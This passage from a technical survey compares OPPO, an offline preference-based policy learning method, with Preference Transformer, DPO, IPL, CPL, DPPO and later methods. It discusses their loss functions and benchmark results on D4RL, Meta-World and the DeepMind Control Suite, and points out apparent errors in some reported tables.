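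Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, avoided D4RL for this reason. They attribute the problem to a "survival instinct", meaning that offline algorithms avoid actions missing from the data. Many of D4RL's recordings show a robot that stays upright and moves forward, so a policy that stays close to them will also stay upright and earn a good return, even if it was trained on the wrong rewards.

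OPPO has no value function, but it learns by imitation, and its results show a similar weakness. On Walker medium-expert, the policy scored 105.0 with $z^*$ as its context and 93.4 with the worst recording. On HalfCheetah medium, the scores were 43.4 and 42.4, so a method could do well on either dataset while learning almost nothing from the labels.

The choice of context matters much more on three other datasets. On Hopper medium-replay, OPPO scored 26.6 with the worst recording as context and 88.9 with $z^*$. The corresponding scores were 6.8 and 71.7 on Walker medium-replay, and 42.6 and 89.6 on HalfCheetah medium-expert. These are the most informative D4RL tests of OPPO. The re-run reproduced the HalfCheetah score exactly, well above the 56.0 that Yu and colleagues measured for imitation, but its two medium-replay scores were far lower than the original ones.

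One possible reason is that the medium-expert data mix two distinct policies, so $z^*$ only has to pick out the better one. The medium-replay data come from an agent that improved gradually, so OPPO has to rank many slightly different behaviours. If this is right, the labels reliably help OPPO only when good recordings are easy to tell from bad ones.

### Tests on other benchmarks

Mu and colleagues tested OPPO on seven tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer or hammering a nail, with 1,000 labels per task. Their scripted teacher skipped pairs of segments whose returns were too close, to imitate a person who can't tell them apart. A "skip rate" of 0.5 or 0.7 set the threshold. For segments of 50 steps with an average reward of 1 per step, the teacher would skip pairs whose returns differed by less than 25 or 35, respectively.

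OPPO's success rates ranged from 0 to 16%, while IQL with true rewards succeeded 72 to 99% of the time. At a skip rate of 0.5, OPPO averaged about 6% over the seven tasks, compared with about 25% for Mu and colleagues' simplest baseline, a two-step method with a Markov reward. On pulling a handle sideways, the baseline succeeded 80% of the time and OPPO less than 1%. Mu and colleagues describe the two methods as on par, which is generous to OPPO.

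Some of these numbers look wrong, however. On five of the seven tasks, OPPO's mean and spread are identical to two decimal places at both skip rates. A match is unsurprising for inserting a peg, where OPPO never succeeded, and could be a coincidence where it almost never did. But if the runs used different labels, a match is very unlikely for opening a drawer (11.67 ± 6.24 both times) and sweeping an object into a target area (15.56 ± 11.57 both times). Either the table repeats the same runs, or the labels had no effect on the policy. Either way, the results can't support Mu and colleagues' claim that skipping hurts OPPO. The team also kept many of OPPO's D4RL settings, such as the 16-dimensional embedding and the margin of 1, which may not suit a robot arm.

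OPPO also did badly on Meta-World in tests by Yu and colleagues, who had modified it to learn ten tasks at once, which it wasn't designed to do. With data from agents trained to near-expert level, their two versions succeeded 14.6% and 15.4% of the time, and most of those successes came from one task, closing a drawer. Plain imitation succeeded 62.2% of the time. OPPO's policy also learns by imitating recordings, so such a large gap suggests that the embeddings or the modifications interfered with that learning, not just that OPPO failed to learn the preferences.

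The results are less one-sided in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026). They used 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, where returns go up to 1,000. The recordings came from agents that had explored without a set task. Each method had 2,000 labels and ran on five seeds.

On four tasks with Quadruped, a four-legged robot, OPPO averaged 569. It scored well above DPPO (309), which also trains a policy without a separate reward, and LiRE (379), which fits a reward to ranked lists of segments. It scored a little below CLARIFY (603) and OPRL (631), both of which could select which pairs to have labelled. OPPO also scored higher than DPPO and LiRE on a two-legged walker, although all five methods scored between 232 and 254 there.

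On the Cheetah robot, OPPO's printed average is 200.9, just below DPPO's 202.3. But its four task scores are 97.9, 113.1, 258.4 and 533.2, which average about 251. With the corrected average, OPPO beats DPPO on all four robots.

OPPO may also have had fewer useful labels than the other methods. The scripted teacher declared a tie when two returns were close, except on a simple moving-point task called PointMass, and ties provide no training signal for OPPO's original loss. Yet OPPO had its worst result on PointMass. The task is to reach one of four corners, and OPPO averaged 24, compared with 338 for OPRL and 571 for FB-PbRL, the method Yang and colleagues propose. Given the other two scores, the recordings must contain enough information to reach at least some of the corners. But an agent that wanders without a goal rarely goes straight to a corner, so a policy that learns by imitation has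 few good examples to copy, whatever its context.

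## How does OPPO differ from Preference Transformer and from DPO-style methods?

The methods differ mainly in what a preference label changes. In Preference Transformer, labels train a reward function, which the policy then learns to maximise. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for language models, labels change the probabilities the policy gives to different answers. In OPPO, labels change the encoder and the optimal context $z^*$, while the policy learns by imitating the recordings.

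### Preference Transformer: labels train a reward

Most two-step methods assume a Markov reward and count every step equally towards a person's judgement. *Preference Transformer* drops both assumptions. It works as follows:

1. A transformer processes a segment of $H$ steps. Its output at step $t$ depends only on the steps up to $t$.
2. A final attention layer turns each output into a reward $\hat r_t$, which can therefore depend on history. The layer also gives each step an importance weight $w_t$, based on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1.
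3. The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ replaces the total reward in the Bradley–Terry model, and the preference labels train the whole network.
4. The network computes a reward for every step in the dataset, and IQL learns a policy from those rewards.

Suppose a three-step segment has rewards of 1, 1 and −5, where the last step is a fall. With equal weights, the segment scores −1. If the fall has a weight of 0.8 and the other steps 0.1 each, it scores −3.8, which is closer to how a person might judge a segment that ends in a fall. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, Preference Transformer's weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. IQL averaged 49.4 on AntMaze with Preference Transformer's reward, 20.2 with a Markov reward and 58.8 with the true reward. Kang and colleagues did not test OPPO on AntMaze.

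Preference Transformer fits the preference labels with an importance-weighted sum of rewards, but IQL receives the rewards without the weights, so the policy maximises a different sum. IQL's policy and value function also take only the current state as input, even though the rewards depend on history. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, call this combination "theoretically inconsistent". In the double backflip, for example, a value function given only the current posture can at best average over the two rotations. OPPO avoids this problem because its encoder can use a trajectory's history, its policy takes the last 20 steps as input, and it has no value function.

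It is unclear how much history matters on the usual benchmarks, though. Hejna and Sadigh retrained an ordinary Markov reward with careful tuning and cut the labelled segments into shorter pieces to get more varied training data. They used the eight human-labelled datasets on which Kang and colleagues also tested OPPO, each with only 100 or 500 comparisons. IQL's scores totalled 670.0 with this reward, compared with 633.5 for Preference Transformer. On Hopper medium-expert, which accounted for most of OPPO's lead over Preference Transformer on the walking and hopping tasks, the Markov reward scored 103.0, close to OPPO's 107.8. Much of that lead may therefore come from a weak baseline rather than a limit of scalar rewards.

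### DPO: labels change the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO within days of OPPO's first appearance. In their setting, a language model receives a prompt $x$ and produces an answer $y$. After fitting a reward $r$, the usual two-step method trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

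The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before this training. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. The best possible policy for this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

It makes high-reward answers more likely than they were under the reference, and $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

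$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives a loss on the policy itself, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big)$$

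Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a probability of 0.8 that a person would choose the preferred answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives only 0.53, so the loss keeps pushing the policy further from the reference. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, and the loss weights the update most heavily when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

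OPPO's preference loss contains the embeddings and $z^*$ but not the policy, so its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is zero. Preference labels affect the policy only indirectly, by changing the embeddings it trains with and the context it is given at test time. Training therefore gives as much weight to imitating a hopper that falls as to imitating one that stays upright.

OPPO needs no reference policy or action probabilities, and it can compare trajectories that start in different states. In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels only because both answers have the same starting point, which two hopper segments rarely do. DPO can still work on long trajectories if the pairs are suitable. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to an AI research agent, using about 21,000 pairs of attempts at the same task.

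Keeping the labels away from the policy could also make it easier to learn new preferences, because only the context would have to change. Yu and colleagues tried something similar with CAMP, keeping its trained diffusion model fixed and learning a new optimal vector for each of five unfamiliar robot-arm tasks. CAMP succeeded 35.8% of the time on average. The paper reports 19.9% for the best baseline, but by the task scores in the same table, the best baseline averages about 26%. CAMP's success rate ranged from 76.8% on pressing a handle to 1.6% on unplugging a peg.

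The drawback is that OPPO can produce only behaviour that its policy has learned to imitate. If no recording shows a hopper recovering from a stumble, conditioning the policy on $z^*$ is unlikely to produce a recovery. The policy might generalise to a useful new combination of movements, but training does not reward this. A method that uses a value function can sometimes do better by joining a good start from one recording to a good finish from another. DPO is also less restricted, since its policy can move away from the reference policy when the preference labels favour doing so.

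### Does OPPO really have no reward model?

Kang and colleagues present OPPO as a way to avoid learning a separate reward function. That is accurate if a reward function has to score individual steps. But OPPO's formulas contain something similar, although the paper doesn't describe it this way. Define the score of a trajectory as its closeness to $z^*$:

$$s(\tau) = -\|z^* - I_\theta(\tau)\|$$

OPPO's preference loss for a pair then becomes

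$$\max\big(m - [s(\tau^+) - s(\tau^-)],\; 0\big)$$

and the Bradley–Terry loss, with $R$ for total reward, is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-[R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)]}\big)$$

OPPO's loss and the Bradley–Terry loss both use a single score for each trajectory and push the preferred trajectory's score above the other's. With OPPO's margin of 1, the two losses have similar values when the scores are close. If the preferred trajectory leads by 0.5, OPPO's loss is 0.5 and the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.47. If it leads by 2, OPPO's loss is zero, while the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.13 and training on it still widens the lead slightly. OPPO therefore learns a scalar score from preferences, but it doesn't learn a reward for each step or use reinforcement learning to maximise one.

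Hejna and Sadigh list OPPO among methods that use contrastive losses "instead of RL", but *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) apparently counts it among two-step methods with a reward-learning phase. The latter paper also trains a model to predict preferences between whole segments and says that this model is not a reward function because it doesn't score single steps. By that definition, OPPO has no reward function either.

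The implicit score weakens Kang and colleagues' argument that a scalar reward is an information bottleneck, because each label in OPPO also acts only through the difference between two numbers. But the policy receives the vector $z^*$, which has 16 dimensions on most datasets, and two trajectories equally far from $z^*$ can have very different embeddings. In Decision Transformer, a target return specifies how well to hop, while $z^*$ could also specify a style of hopping. CAMP's poor results with a one-dimensional embedding are consistent with this, although they concern what the policy receives rather than how people's preferences are modelled.

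But much of the extra detail in an embedding comes from learning to predict actions rather than from the labels. When Kang and colleagues stopped the labels from updating the encoder, 50,000 labels determined at most 16 numbers, and OPPO still kept about 95% of its total score. That suggests scoring well on the benchmark required little information about preferences. The stronger argument for OPPO's design is that it avoids the errors of value learning.

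### Three close relatives

Several other methods also do without a reward network, but they keep different parts of the two-step method. Hejna and Sadigh's Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) keeps the value function. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so rearranging gives the reward that a value function implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

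Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry model, so the labels train $Q$ directly. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparison between two segments of equal length, so IPL also penalises large implied rewards. Without the penalty, its score on Hopper medium-replay fell from 73.6 to 10.4. On the eight human-labelled datasets, IPL's total score was 633.7, practically the same as Preference Transformer's, and IPL used less than a tenth as many parameters.

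Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), from Hejna and colleagues, is closer to DPO. It assumes that people prefer the segment with less regret. Hejna and colleagues give the example of two segments that both fail to reach a goal. If only reaching the goal earns a reward, their totals are equal, even when one moves towards the goal and the other away from it. Regret separates them. CPL measures it with the advantage $A^*(s,a)$, which is how much better or worse an action is than what the optimal policy would do. If training also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, the advantage has a simple form:

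$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly randomness in the policy is rewarded. CPL replaces total reward with the discounted sum of these log-probabilities over a segment, so it can train the policy directly on the preference labels. DPO is the special case in which each segment has one step and both segments in a pair start from the same state.

On four Hopper and Walker datasets with human labels, CPL scored 339.0 in total and Preference Transformer scored 352.4. CPL did worst on Walker medium-replay, where it scored 48.3 to Preference Transformer's 76.6. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this dataset's labels don't follow the regret model because one person produced them using rules planned in advance. OPPO's human-label test included the same dataset, so its result there may be weak evidence of how it performs with more spontaneous judgements.

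*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPPO, whose preference loss most resembles OPPO's. The loss measures the average distance between the recorded actions in a segment and the policy's actions in the same states. It pulls the policy towards the preferred segment and away from the other, whereas OPPO's loss moves $z^*$ in this way. As a result, DPPO's policy learns to avoid bad behaviour, while OPPO's learns to imitate it and relies on $z^*$ to avoid reproducing it. DPPO still has two stages, because before training the policy it trains a network to predict preferences and uses the predictions to label pairs from the whole dataset.

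DPPO's results are also some of the best evidence for skipping value learning. On two datasets in which a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom handles a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7. IQL averaged 48.0 with Preference Transformer's rewards and 52.6 with the true ones, so a badly learned reward can't explain the whole gap. An and colleagues suspect that value learning works poorly with so many action dimensions. The evidence is limited because IQL's scores with true rewards varied by about 37 points between seeds.

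| Method | What the labels train | What determines a segment's score | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | Reward network | Weighted sum of history-dependent rewards | IQL on the learned rewards |
| IPL | Value function | Rewards implied by the value function | Offline reinforcement learning |
| DPO | Policy | Probability of the answer relative to the reference policy | Preference loss |
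| CPL | Policy | Log-probabilities of the actions | Preference loss |
| DPPO | Preference predictor, which then labels pairs for the policy | Distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones | Preference loss |
| OPPO | Encoder and $z^*$ | Distance between the embedding and $z^*$ | Imitation |

A policy trained with the basic CPL or DPPO loss can move away from both segments, as long as it moves further from the less preferred one, much as OPPO's $z^*$ can drift away from the recordings. An and colleagues therefore give the less preferred segment a smaller weight, which penalizes moving away from both. Hejna and colleagues adapted this correction for CPL, but OPPO has no such correction.

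### What later methods kept

Later methods have mostly reused OPPO's embedding space and replaced its policy. CAMP keeps the triplet loss and the learned optimum, but its diffusion model plans a sequence of future states instead of choosing actions. A second network then predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. Mu and colleagues' CLARIFY uses a similar encoder to find pairs that an annotator can easily tell apart, then trains an ordinary reward model on the resulting labels.

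FB-PbRL, from Yang and colleagues, searches for $z^*$ with a contrastive loss as OPPO does, but trains its policy with value functions. Yang and colleagues prove a link between that loss and the Bradley–Terry model when the reward is a linear function of learned features, so in that setting searching for the best context is closely related to fitting a reward. The value functions may explain FB-PbRL's large lead over OPPO on PointMass, where good examples to imitate were probably scarce.
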